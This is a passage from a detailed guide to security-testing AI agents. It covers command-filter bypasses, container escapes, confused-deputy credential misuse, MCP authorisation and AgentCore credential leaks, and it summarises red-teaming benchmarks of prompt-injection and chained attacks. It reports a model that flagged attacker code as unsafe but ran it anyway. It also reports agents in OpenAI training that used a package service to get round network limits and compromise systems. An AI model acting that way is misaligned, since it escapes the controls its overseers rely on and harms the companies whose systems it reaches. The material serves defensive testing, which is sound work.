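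Both kinds of attacker could exploit a weakly restricted terminal tool, which passes text commands to the operating system, to reach the host and other customers' projects. This is the more serious result because attackers could read someone else's project without its owner doing anything.

The second product, the platform for building agents, also let users publish them at a public address. The attacker was an ordinary user of the platform, and the testers wanted to know whether such a user could reach beyond an agent's intended limits. They didn't count building a malicious agent as an attack, since anyone could do that and it would reveal nothing about the platform.

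Two of the tools let users run any Python code on the company's servers. One was a code interpreter operated by the model. When the testers asked for code that would give an outsider control of the machine, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The other was the custom tool builder, whose debugging screen bypassed the model. The developers had imposed few restrictions because they saw the platform as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before deploying an agent.

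The code ran in a container, a packaged environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of its machine. Besides unrestricted outside connections and leftover data, the testers found security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Eykholt and colleagues think this material could have helped an attacker move further into the company's systems, but they do not report doing so.

### Why the command filter failed

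The developers of the bug-fixing assistant had tried to make its terminal tool safe by filtering commands. They wrote a list of permitted commands, starting with those that agents often used in benchmark tests and leaving out any they considered dangerous. They also banned certain options within the permitted commands. The filter compared each command with these patterns.

This approach failed for two reasons. First, many ordinary commands have little-known features that can start other programs, so a command that seems only to search or edit files may be able to run almost anything. The developers had blocked some of these features but missed others. Second, once a command matched the permitted list, the filter skipped the check for forbidden commands, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

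The second mistake would have been easy to fix, but the first is harder to fix by extending the list. The filter checked how a command was written, but the damage depended on what the command could do. There are usually many ways to write a command with the same effect, and an attacker needed only one that the developers had missed. Other products have had similar problems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but one command that did not need approval could send data out as a side effect, and an attacker could use it to leak secret keys. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw's security audit detected a dangerous piece of code only when it was laid out in a particular way.

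The faulty filter led to a serious breach because the host was poorly isolated. In a well-isolated container, an attacker who got past the filter could have damaged only one temporary copy of one project. This container could connect to outside servers and reach the storage that held everyone's copies. The developers had relied on cloud infrastructure that already hosted their other applications, and its monitoring was designed to detect unusual activity from outside. It did not flag the agent's commands because they came from a trusted internal service.

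### Whether agents have become more secure

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 to judge whether agents had become more secure since their tests, but did not retest the two commercial products. They found more defences than in 2025. OpenClaw restricts who may talk to it and which tools it may use, can run tools in containers, and has add-ons scanned for malicious code. Its developers also listed formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, but the supporting material is no longer public.

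Even so, they judge OpenClaw "powerful, but still vulnerable". Its main session runs outside any container by default and usually has all the user's privileges. OpenClaw can change its own code and settings, so an injected instruction could in theory make it switch off its defences. They regard this as an inherent consequence of letting an agent act as its user. They also worry that users may weaken the protection without noticing, because the access rules are complex, applying at several levels and overriding one another.

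This is limited evidence about progress, because a free personal assistant in 2026 is not directly comparable with two commercial products in 2025. Eykholt and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that companies often copy ideas or code from such projects. Later tests by Pirch and colleagues give the choice some support. They tried 16 attacks on each of four agents in May 2026, mostly using the recommended settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. OpenClaw failed all 16. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container, failed 11. IronClaw, a version built for security, and Nanobot, a deliberately small version, failed seven each, although a few of the attacks did not apply to them.

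No agent in that study prevented one user from extracting another's data or stopped an attacker from messaging unauthorised people. But the spread between seven and 16 shows that design matters a great deal. Three agents used a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, and most of the sandboxing attacks against them failed. The others succeeded because small mistakes exposed one agent's settings and another's standing instructions.

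### Familiar flaws and new ones

Eykholt and colleagues argue that many agent vulnerabilities are "not fundamentally novel" and belong to types that security specialists have known for years. Their own test results fit this claim well, since an incomplete command filter, an overprivileged container and leftover data would be ordinary findings in a test of any web service.

Larger surveys have had similar results. Two thirds of the 24 flaws that He and colleagues examined were command injection, remote code execution or path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. *AgentBound* (2025) cites a study of 1,899 MCP servers in which a conventional vulnerability detector found security flaws in about 7%, most often exposed credentials.

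However, both methods were likely to find familiar flaws. A conventional detector is built to look for them, and He and colleagues drew their cases from CVE, a public catalogue that mainly records defects in particular pieces of software. Their sample is also small, with 24 of 119 records kept and the rest excluded mainly because "MCP" has other meanings in computing. Microsoft counts 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software for 2025 alone, though it doesn't explain its method. These figures show that familiar flaws are common in agent software, but new kinds may be common too.

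*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead traces eleven attacks on real products to violations of five established security principles, such as least privilege. All eleven violated the principle that information should flow only where it is permitted. This result is useful for designers, but the principle is broad enough to cover almost any leak, so it is unclear how much of the result is new.

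Microsoft's red team disagrees. After a year of tests, it added seven types of failure to its list, and it argues that at least one did not exist before agents. An attacker who compromises a supplier of agent tools can change an agent's behaviour by putting a few sentences of ordinary English in a tool's description, without the malicious code used in attacks on conventional software suppliers. A scanner that looks for such code would find nothing. Microsoft compares another of the seven types, in which one agent exaggerates its permissions to another, to the older confused deputy problem, so not all of them are entirely new.

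Agents also make some old security flaws harder to repair. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes four difficulties with applying old principles to agents. A model that refuses a harmful request 99% of the time still fails to refuse it 1% of the time, which an attacker can exploit. The permissions an agent needs change with every task. Its actions may be individual clicks and keystrokes, which are hard to write sensible rules for. And it has to follow some of the instructions it reads, such as those in a tool's documentation, so its developers can't make it ignore them all.

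The five steps help reconcile the two views. Most faults in checking values and running tools are old, and an experienced web tester could find them with existing methods. Faults in selecting tools and handling their results are newer, because they depend on text influencing a model. IBM's attack on the bug-fixing assistant involved both kinds. It began with an issue that steered the model, which nobody knows how to prevent reliably, but it succeeded because of a poor filter and a poor container, which developers can fix. A tester with limited time should cover the old flaws first, then test descriptions and returned text separately, since conventional scanners will miss the flaws there.

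### Repairs outside the model

The repairs with the best support would work even if the model did exactly what an attacker wanted.

The simplest approach is to make tools narrower. The ticket agent's mail tool could accept only a customer number and a summary. The harness would supply the recipient, so a manipulated model could not choose one. The bug-fixing assistant could have had separate functions for searching and editing a project's files instead of a general terminal. Narrow tools take more work to build, and an agent with only narrow tools can do less. The tools also have to stay narrow. Microsoft says that agents built in Copilot Studio use predefined actions and cannot add new ones until someone republishes the agent.

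For tools that have to remain flexible, a separate program can check each call against written rules before it runs. It gives the same result for the same call every time, and an attacker can't get around a rule through persuasion. But the protection depends on the quality of the rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states that its guarantee does not cover harmful actions that the policy allows, and assumes the policy matches what the user intended. Even a program that enforced its rules perfectly would have let the update agent delete the firewall logs if the rules allowed it to write anywhere. Testers should therefore examine the rules as well as try to get around them.

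Sources disagree about whether a second model can check an agent's tool calls. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a secondary agent that compares new tasks with policy, as one of several layers of defence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that such a model is unpredictable and open to the same kinds of manipulation as the agent it supervises. It accepts that models can help with planning and judgement, provided that a separate mechanism enforces the limits. This seems right, because a second model may catch harmful calls that no rule covers, but the organisation shouldn't rely on it to block a call that must never happen. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also concedes that controls outside the model can make agents slower, less useful and more expensive to build.

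Isolation limits the damage when a harmful call gets through. Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted, running it under an account with few privileges, and removing unnecessary programs and secrets from the container. Isolation has to cover every route to a tool. IronClaw, for example, runs tools in a sandbox when it calls them directly, but not when it calls them through an MCP server. Testers should therefore try the same forbidden action through each route. Eykholt and colleagues doubt that most developers can build good isolation themselves, and want researchers to supply hardened sandboxes that developers can add with a few lines of code.

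Limits on outgoing connections make it harder to steal data or control a compromised machine from outside. In both of IBM's tests, a short list of permitted destinations would have blocked the testers' direct connections to their own servers. The limits need to cover messages as well as web traffic. NemoClaw blocked attempts to fetch arbitrary web pages, but an attacker could still use it to message people who had never contacted it.

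An agent can also get around the limits if a permitted destination forwards its requests. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards turned off, agents could not connect directly to the internet but could use a shared service for downloading software packages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they used that service to make arbitrary requests to the internet and to communicate between runs that were supposed to be separate. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A tester should therefore check what each permitted destination will fetch, store or forward on the agent's behalf.

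## Testing how agents use the credentials they are given

Narrow tools and good isolation limit the calls an agent can make, but the service that receives a call usually has no information about those limits. It acts if the credential is valid and permits the call. A tester therefore has to examine each credential separately, starting with how the agent got it.

### Three ways to give an agent authority

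The easiest way to give an agent access to a website is to let it use the user's session. When a user logs in, the site gives her browser a temporary pass and accepts later requests that carry it. An agent working inside her browser sends its requests with the same pass. This is appealing largely because it needs no setup, but it gives the agent all her rights on that site, including some she would never think of handing over, such as the right to change the address where the site sends password resets.

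A company can instead create a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The agent uses this account for every user, so the account needs enough access for all of them, and the service it connects to cannot identify which user made a request. If one employee is allowed to see only northern customers, the harness or the tool has to enforce that limit. If neither does, even the most junior user gets all the access the account has.

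The third option is OAuth, the common standard for granting one program access to another without sharing a password. The employee logs in on the mail provider's own page, sees which permissions the agent wants, and agrees. The provider then issues a token that carries only those permissions, known as scopes, and expires, often after about an hour. Many providers also issue a longer-lived token that the agent can exchange for new ones. Testers should check for this second token, because the agent may be able to use it to keep its access for months. Scopes are also broad. A provider may have one for sending mail, but none for sending a single message to a single colleague.

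| How the agent gets authority | Name in the service's log | What a misled agent exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed session | The user, often with no sign that an agent acted | Everything the user can do in that session |
| Shared service account | The account, without the person who asked | Everything the account can reach, for all the people it serves |
| OAuth token from a user | Usually the user and the application she approved | Whatever the scopes permit until the token expires or someone revokes it |

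OAuth can also issue a token to a program in its own name, with no user involved. Such a token has the same weaknesses as a service account, so when a client's developers say that their agent "uses OAuth", the tester should ask whether its tokens are issued on behalf of a user or to the agent itself.

The ticket agent mixes these methods, so one request can leave an entry under the employee's name in the mail log and another under a shared account in the database log. A simple test is to make a single request, collect every log entry it produces, and ask a colleague who did not see the request to work out who made it and what they asked for.

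### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the main danger of delegated authority in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging information. The company had also given the compiler permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics about its own use. The same directory held the company's billing records.

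One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. He had no right to change that file himself. But the operating system checked the compiler's rights, which covered the whole directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from the company to record statistics and authority from the customer to write to the customer's files, but it had no way to state which authority it was using when it opened a file. He preferred a design based on capabilities. A capability is a reference to a file that also carries the right to use it. Under that design, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

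The problem is harder with an AI agent. The compiler received the customer's file name in a known place, so a programmer could have added a check there. The ticket agent reads the employee's request and the customer's ticket together, and the resulting call has no field that shows which one the agent was following.

A thief copies a credential and uses it from his own machine, whereas in a confused deputy attack the attacker misleads the agent into using its own credential for him. A company can make stolen credentials useless by tying each one to a particular machine, but this doesn't stop a misled agent, because its calls come from the right machine. Testers need to try both attacks and report the results separately.

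### The procurement agent

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies illustrate the confused deputy with a hypothetical company that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. An ordinary user could not take these actions, yet they trigger no alert.

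The logs look legitimate because what they record is true. For example, the finance system records that the procurement agent approved a payment to a particular supplier at a particular time. The agent's key was valid, and approving payments is its job. Someone hunting for an intruder would look for an unknown account, a failed login or a connection from an unusual place, and would find none of them. The entry doesn't show where the request came from, because nobody sent that information to the finance system.

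Adding the requester's name to the log would help somewhat. Token Exchange, a 2020 extension to OAuth, lets a token identify both a program and the person it acts for. If an employee with no authority over payments had requested this payment, her name would appear beside the agent's. But if the agent was working for an honest manager when a compromised tool steered it, the log would show the manager's name, which might wrongly implicate her.

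A tester can reproduce both versions in an isolated copy. In one, the tester replaces the low-risk tool with a hostile one and tries to get a payment approved for a fictional supplier with no contract. In the other, an employee account without approval rights asks for the payment. The tester then mixes the resulting entries with genuine ones and gives them to the people who normally review the finance log. If they cannot pick out the bad payments, the company has a problem with its log review as well as with the access.

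Most of the damage in this scenario depends on permissions the agent doesn't need. To check an invoice, it only needs read access to the contract. The finance system could also refuse any payment that doesn't match an order a person has already approved.

### Six failures to look for

In all the credential tests, the tester tries each credential directly as well as through the agent. An agent's refusal to open another customer's record shows that the model was cautious on that occasion. But if the tester can get the record by presenting the agent's key to the database, the key permits access, and a differently worded request may get the agent to open the record.

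Testers most often look for excess permissions, to check that least privilege is enforced. Huang's guide for the Cloud Security Alliance recommends giving an agent the minimum permissions for one task and then trying to reach something outside that task. It also recommends checking that the agent's network access covers only the destinations it needs. Another check, which takes less work, is to list everything a credential permits and compare the list with what the agent used over the past few months. The ticket agent's database key would immediately fail this check. Someone who knows the business should review the unused permissions before anyone removes them, because an annual task may depend on one.

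Some systems check permission only at start-up, as in the agencies' example of the outside scheduling component. The control is to authorise every call. To test it, the tester starts a long task, has an administrator withdraw a right the task needs, and checks whether the next call fails. If the call succeeds, the tester measures how long the old permission lasts. Part of the delay may be deliberate, since many services accept a token until it expires without asking the issuer again. A token with an hour left can therefore work for an hour after the company has closed the employee's account, and the company has to decide whether that delay is acceptable.

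An agent may also keep elevated rights after finishing the task that needed them. Huang's permission tests check that these rights end with the task and don't carry over from one online service to another. They also check whether a series of linked tasks lets the agent build up a combination of rights that no single task would justify. The control is to revoke rights automatically, and the tester should confirm at the service that they have been revoked. Tasks that fail deserve extra attention, because if one crashes halfway, the software may never reach the step that gives up the rights.

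When several agents share one key, a thief who steals it from the least secure agent can do everything the key permits. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that malicious actors can steal keys that are shared, unchanging or poorly protected. People also hesitate to withdraw a shared key after an incident because they aren't sure what else will stop working. The control is to give each agent a separate identity. A tester can check this by having two agents perform the same harmless action and seeing whether the service's log shows which agent performed each one.

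Agents can often read secrets in their environment because developers commonly pass keys to programs through environment variables, which are named values that any code inside the program can read. This is reasonable when the developers wrote all the code, but an agent may run code that a model has just written or that came from a stranger's file. A barrier between the place where the agent's code runs and the place that holds its credentials reduces this risk. To test the barrier, the tester plants a worthless but recognisable key and searches for it in prompts, replies, saved memory and outgoing traffic. In a stronger design, a separate program holds the real key and adds it to approved outgoing requests, so the agent never has it. This also helps protect against agents that pick up credentials without any attacker's help.

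Finally, an agent may pass its rights to sub-agents that it creates to handle parts of a task. The easiest option for a developer is to give each sub-agent a copy of the parent's credential, but then a sub-agent that only has to read one contract can also approve payments. The agencies recommend forbidding unapproved delegation unless each grant has an expiry time and the system records the whole chain of grants. Huang's related role-inheritance tests check whether an agent that takes on several roles in turn stays within the limits of each, and whether any monitoring detects an abnormal change of role. To test sub-agents, the tester gives the parent a task with a read-only part, then tries to change something using the credential of the sub-agent that handles that part. The tester should try again after the parent has finished, because a sub-agent's rights may outlast the job.

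### Two cases from Amazon's agent platform

On 28 September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust published research showing how readable secrets and excess permissions combine. The research concerned Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for building and running agents. AWS gives developers ready-made code for the platform, including a helper that installs extra software packages in Code Interpreter, a sandbox where agents can run programs.

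A customer can attach an execution role, which is a set of permissions, to that sandbox. AWS then gives programs in the sandbox temporary credentials for using those permissions. The helper put the package's name into a command without checking it properly. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, reports that a crafted name could therefore make the sandbox run an attacker's commands, and that BeyondTrust's researchers used this flaw to read the role's credentials.

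The exposure required that text an attacker could influence reach the helper, that the customer be using a vulnerable version, and that the sandbox have a role attached. The first condition is easier to meet with an agent than it sounds. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) describes the attacker as a remote authenticated user, but BeyondTrust points out that the text could also come from untrusted content the agent had processed, or from a list of required packages in somebody else's project.

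AWS's bulletin on the original flaw, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), attributes it to an incomplete list of forbidden input, much like the command filter that failed in IBM's test. AWS released a stricter check in April, but Sergio Garcia, the BeyondTrust researcher, got around that too, as Smith (2026) recounts in *A Package Name Was All It Took*. The July version instead marks the name so that the system treats it as text and never as a command, and it has tighter rules on which names are acceptable. AWS rated both flaws 7.3 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 8.4 on a newer one. It told customers to install the July version or a later one and not to pass untrusted or model-generated package names to the helper.

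The isolation around the sandbox held throughout. An attacker's next steps depended on the AWS role the customer had attached. Without a role, there would have been no AWS credentials to steal, and a narrow role would have limited their use. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role where the code needs no AWS access and tightly limiting the role where it does. BeyondTrust sells software for managing privileged access, so the advice suits its business, but it also follows from what the researchers found.

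The credentials were already temporary, but the researchers still read them, and anyone who can run commands in the sandbox can use a credential before it expires. BeyondTrust also noted that an attacker's activity could look like ordinary application activity in AWS's logs. This is the problem the agencies imagined for their procurement agent, but on a real platform.

Another company, Zenity, published a related attack ten days later. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how anyone who could chat with one publicly reachable AgentCore agent could obtain its AWS credentials with a single message. The default role behind those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including their source code, private conversations, memory and stored keys. Cornelißen thinks only the first step was new and that cloud teams have known the rest of the pattern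 for years.

AWS does not regard this as a vulnerability, but it had made the first step harder by February and, according to Zenity, narrowed the default role between June and the end of September. For a tester, the default role matters more than whether this is called a vulnerability, because developers who accept a provider's default grant permissions that nobody in their company chose. Testers should check what each role permits now, since a provider's later change may not have applied to it.

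### Shorter tokens and separate identities

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend remedies that would address most of the six failures. They recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done, and limiting each credential to only the resources, operations and period the job requires. For high-impact actions, they recommend issuing the credential only at the moment it is needed. The ticket agent, for example, might receive a token that can read one customer's tickets for ten minutes.

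If the model decides what access a job requires, text that misleads the model can also widen the token's permissions. Leaving the decision to ordinary software means a developer has to write rules for each type of task, which is hard because an agent's work changes with every request. A workable division is for the harness to set the customer and the time limit from the employee's original request, before the model has read anything a stranger wrote. The services also have to support permissions this narrow. A ticket system whose narrowest permission is "read tickets" cannot issue a token for one customer, so a separate program in front of it has to enforce the limit.

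A separate identity for each agent would make logs clearer and let a company withdraw one agent's access without disturbing the others. The agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Much of this work is still only planned or in preview. In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The centre proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards, such as OAuth, and invited public comment.

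In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) listed agent identity and security for large organisations among the protocol's priorities. In December, AWS previewed identities for individual agents at its annual conference, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. Clients can't be expected to have a preview feature in place, so a tester who finds several agents on one account should recommend separate service accounts, which have been available for decades and provide most of the same functions.

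The agencies recommend a central program that allows or refuses each request as it arrives, using the current identity and permissions. This would have caught the procurement agent's outdated permissions if someone had updated the rules. However, the check delays every call, and everything else depends on the program, so a developer under pressure to keep the service running may have set requests to go through whenever the program fails.

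### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through MCP, so its authorisation rules determine much of what a tester will find. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, counts five stages of these rules in the official record of changes since 2024 and warns that older servers may have fallen behind. The version each server follows is therefore worth recording in the inventory.

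*Authorization* (2025), part of the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), makes authorisation optional. A server that supports it and communicates over the web should follow the protocol's OAuth-based rules. A server that runs as a local program on the user's machine should take its credentials from the environment, which is convenient, but other code may be able to read them there. Because a server can conform to the standard without any authorisation, a tester whose client says its tools "comply with MCP" still doesn't know whether those tools use it.

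For web servers that do use authorisation, the 2025 rules address one form of the confused deputy. A server must accept only tokens issued for it. Otherwise, someone who obtained a token for a calendar server could use it on the finance server. A server also must not pass a client's token on to another service. If it did, the finance system behind it would receive a token meant for a different server and could not identify the real caller. Testers can check the first rule by presenting a valid token issued for a different server, which the server should reject.

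The current version of the Model Context Protocol is dated 28 July 2026, and its listed main changes include "authorization hardening". Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that authorization keeps needing work because a typical deployment involves more than a user and an application. It can include a host program, several clients and several servers, with trust relationships that cross company boundaries.

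The protocol also no longer has sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls issues a handle, a kind of reference number, and the client returns it as an ordinary value in a later tool call. This should discourage developers from checking permission once at the start and relying on that check afterwards. But a misled model could change the handle, as it could any other value. A tester should take a handle that a server issued for one user and try it from another user's account. If it works, the server is accepting the handle without checking whether that user has permission to use it.

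### A valid token used for the wrong purpose

Suppose the company with the procurement agent adopts all these remedies. The agent has its own identity, and for each invoice it receives a token that lasts ten minutes and permits one payment of up to £5,000 to an approved supplier. The finance system checks the token when the payment arrives. A dishonest supplier on the approved list can still send an invoice for £4,900 of goods that nobody ordered, worded so that the agent accepts it. The payment is within the token's limits, which could not reasonably be made narrower.

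More cryptography would not help. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. This is a good defence against impostors and tampered programs, but the agent that paid this invoice would pass the check because the supplier changed only what it read. A signature on the payment order would prove only that the order came from the agent, which is not in dispute.

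Companies can shrink the gap by giving the receiving service more to check. If the finance system compares each payment with a purchase order and a record of delivery, the false invoice fails because it doesn't match facts that the agent does not control. European rules for online payments similarly require the customer's approval code to be specific to the amount and the payee. This works for payments because a few numbers capture most of what the payer wanted.

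Limiting permissions works less well for the ticket agent. The harness can allow it to send only one email, to the account owner, but the mail service can't check whether the summary in that email is honest. If text in a customer's ticket leads the agent to leave out a serious complaint, the agent has still used its own credential to email the correct person. The tester should record this as misuse of a correctly limited credential, not as excess permission. Otherwise the company will probably respond by narrowing a token that was never too broad.

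## Testing chains of actions across systems

Narrow tools and limited credentials restrict each tool call separately, so they may not prevent harm from a chain of calls that are each permitted. Testers therefore have to examine what passes between calls as well as the calls themselves.

Sometimes text that an agent reads in one system determines what it writes in another. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to update a customer's account note and email a summary to the account owner. An attacker has put a false address in the note, and the agent sends the summary there. The mail tool works correctly, and the employee asked for an email. Checking only the email won't reveal that the address came from text the attacker wrote.

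A series of permitted steps can also produce a result nobody authorised, even without any hostile text. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that settles a customer's disputed subscription and sends a closing summary to the billing team. The agent looks up the charges, refunds, order and internal ticket, then posts the summary in a Slack channel. An outside debt-collection company shares that channel, so it receives the customer's address, purchases and refunds, along with details from the ticket. The user wanted each step, but nobody had agreed to send this combination of information outside the company.

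*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes how separately authorised calls can together give an agent more access than the policy writers intended. Many checks miss this. *Mind the GAP* (2026), for example, uses a rule checker that judges each call alone, and leaves sequences to future work.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of who authorised an action from the question of where its data came from. A check on a single call tends to merge the two. The employee authorised an email to the account owner, but the address came from somebody else. The billing user authorised a summary whose contents came from systems closed to outsiders. Testers can ask both questions about every call that writes or sends something.

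### From a scheduling component to refunds

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe a customer-support scenario in which an attacker starts with an outside scheduling component and ends up among the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies list their recommended controls separately from the scenario. The controls match its steps roughly as follows.

| Step | Control that could stop the chain here | What could still go wrong |
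|---|---|---|
| The company connects the component and gives it broad access | A review of its privileges, and an approved list of components and versions | Nobody knows exactly what access the component needs |
| An attacker takes over the component | Checks that the component is current and comes from a trusted source | The supplier itself distributes the hostile version |
| The support agent uses sensitive account functions for the attacker | A permission check on every request | The check recognises the agent but ignores the purpose |
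| The attacker reaches the billing and refunds agents | Separate zones for high-risk agents, with strict controls on handoffs | The refunds agent trusts any request from the support agent |
| A refund goes out | A person's approval for high-impact actions | The approver sees only what the compromised agents supply |

The fourth row probably matters most, because a barrier in front of the refunds agent helps against anything that compromises the support agent, including a hostile ticket, while a privilege review helps only against this component. The barrier is harder to build than it looks on a network diagram, because support staff have good reasons to request refunds. If the two agents must exchange requests, the refunds agent (or preferably the software around it) has to compare each request with the original order and payment.

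For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies recommend approval by several agents. This can catch one agent's mistake, but it adds little if all of them read the same false text. A tester can check for this weakness by giving every approving agent the same misleading ticket in an isolated copy of the system.

A test that starts outside and works inwards may never reach the later controls. If the privilege review is good, the testers spend their ten days on the first row, and the client learns nothing about refunds. It is better to test each control as if the earlier ones had failed. The client gives control of the component for one exercise and of the support agent for another to the testers, who report how far they get from each starting point.

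### AgentRedBench

Dingeto and Leeney published their benchmark in June 2026. Its main set has 215 scenarios across 24 business integrations, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Jira. Another 50 scenarios are chains, in which the agent reads hostile text in one integration that is meant to make it change something in another.

In every scenario, a user makes a legitimate request, and the attacker can only leave text where the agent will read it. A model writes new attack text for each run. A program places it in a simulated integration, the agent under test carries out the user's request, and a model judges the record of the run. The attacks exploit details the user left open, such as who should receive a message or what it should contain. Dingeto and Leeney chose these attacks because leading models already resist cruder commands fairly well.

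With no added defence, attack success rates in the main scenarios ranged from 32% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% against Gemini 3 Flash, across eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For OpenAI's three models, the rates were between 64% and 73%. All these rates include partial successes.

Results for the chained scenarios exist for only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 50 attacks, 34 succeeded (68%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 80%). (One appendix still counts 49 chained scenarios and defers the experiments to a later version.) Attacks on Haiku succeeded more often on the main set, at 79.5%, but this doesn't show that chains are safer, because the attacker had five attempts at each main scenario and only three at each chain, and the main scenarios had been chosen using Haiku.

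After each failed attempt, the attacking model saw the judge's comments and could rewrite its text. Successful attacks took 1.67 attempts on average. About 65% of them worked on the first attempt and 82% within two. The average ranged from 1.07 for Gemini 3 Flash to 2.41 for GPT-5.4, so trying each attack only once would underestimate the risk more for GPT-5.4 than for Gemini 3 Flash.

Dingeto and Leeney also separated the effects of repetition and rewriting, using 96 scenarios with Haiku as the target. A single attempt succeeded in 55% of scenarios. Replaying the same text up to three times raised this to 69%, and rewriting it after each failure raised it to 77%. The gain from rewriting over replaying could be due to chance, because its confidence interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 21.

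Dingeto and Leeney began with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack had at least partly worked on Haiku. They therefore call the rates an upper bound and put more weight on the ranking of the models. But the selection also affects the ranking, because choosing scenarios where attacks worked on Haiku makes it look worse relative to Sonnet.

The breakdown by integration is also hard to reconcile with the headline figure for Gemini 3 Flash. The breakdown covers 107 scenarios and shows about 57 successes, so the overall success rate could not exceed 77% even if every attack outside the breakdown had worked. The breakdown may come from runs made before Dingeto and Leeney fixed a fault in the attacking model.

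Haiku wrote the attacks and judged them, which could have biased the results. GPT-5.4 judged 178 attempts again and agreed with Haiku 92% of the time on whether harm had occurred. Where they disagreed, GPT-5.4 usually found harm that Haiku had missed, so there is no sign that Haiku inflated the rates. But the services were all simulated, and Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne, which sells software for connecting agents to business services. Newer models have since replaced all eight models tested. The published code may be the most useful part for a client, because testers can use it to write scenarios about the client's own integrations.

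### Limits stated in the user's request

Two other types of attack succeeded between 0% and 2% of the time on all eight models. In these attacks, hostile text contained instructions either to change extra fields during an authorised update or to use an additional tool. The users' requests in these scenarios set explicit limits, such as updating only a ticket's description.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is less solid than it looks. The three other attack types account for all 215 main scenarios, and Dingeto and Leeney don't state how many scenarios produced the 0–2% result. They also didn't run the same attack with and without the limit, so the result may be due to weaker attacks rather than the limit. A tester can easily make that comparison.

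A user's limit also covers only the actions it names. In one published example, the user forbids the agent to change calendar events or send email, but the attack works through the agent's reply to the user, which the request doesn't restrict.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support for the idea that precise requests are safer. It sorts users' tasks by how much the user specified. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the agent to do whatever a document said than when the user named the action, with or without its details. Employees delegate work partly to avoid spelling it out, so a company shouldn't depend on them to write careful requests. The harness can add standard limits to each type of task and enforce the most important ones in software.

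### The guard, and what nobody has tested

Dingeto and Leeney propose a guard model, a small text classifier that inspects each tool result before the agent reads it and blocks any that appear to contain an attack. On scenarios where attacks had already succeeded, the guard reduced the attack success rate from 86–88% to 10–11% for each of three models. It blocked none of 110 harmless results and took about 39 milliseconds per result. In a separate detection test, it caught 132 of 133 hostile results, while the best of four existing open-source guards caught 13. Those guards were trained on chat conversations, which look quite different from the contents of a customer database.

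The main comparison used the same attacks with and without the guard, so the attacker could not adapt to it. This is a serious gap. Ma and colleagues tested another classifier, PIGuard, which blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. When they let the attacks adapt, 28% succeeded.

The evidence on chains is also indirect. Dingeto and Leeney gave the guard the tool results that Haiku had read during the chained attacks. It detected 88% of the 220 hostile results and flagged none of the 192 harmless ones. But they didn't run the chains with the guard in place, so it is unclear how many of the 34 successful attacks it would have stopped. The guard would not help with the billing summary, because that chain contains no hostile text to detect.

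### Harm built from harmless steps

Jung and colleagues at Meta published X-AgentRed in October 2026 to find chains like the billing case. Their simulated world has 914 tools across 30 services. A red-teaming model records what each tool needs to run and what it produces, then links one tool to another if the first can supply something the second needs. This leaves 29,367 links, about 3.5% of the possible pairs. The model follows those links backwards from tools that could do damage and turns the resulting paths into realistic tasks, each with a safe way to complete it.

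Each of four target models was tested on 250 scenarios. Harm occurred in 7.6% of scenarios for Claude Opus 4.8, 18.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% for GLM-5.2. The planned paths behind the harmful cases typically had eight or nine steps, and at most twelve. Longer paths were not reliably more harmful, perhaps because each extra step gives the agent another chance to detect a problem.

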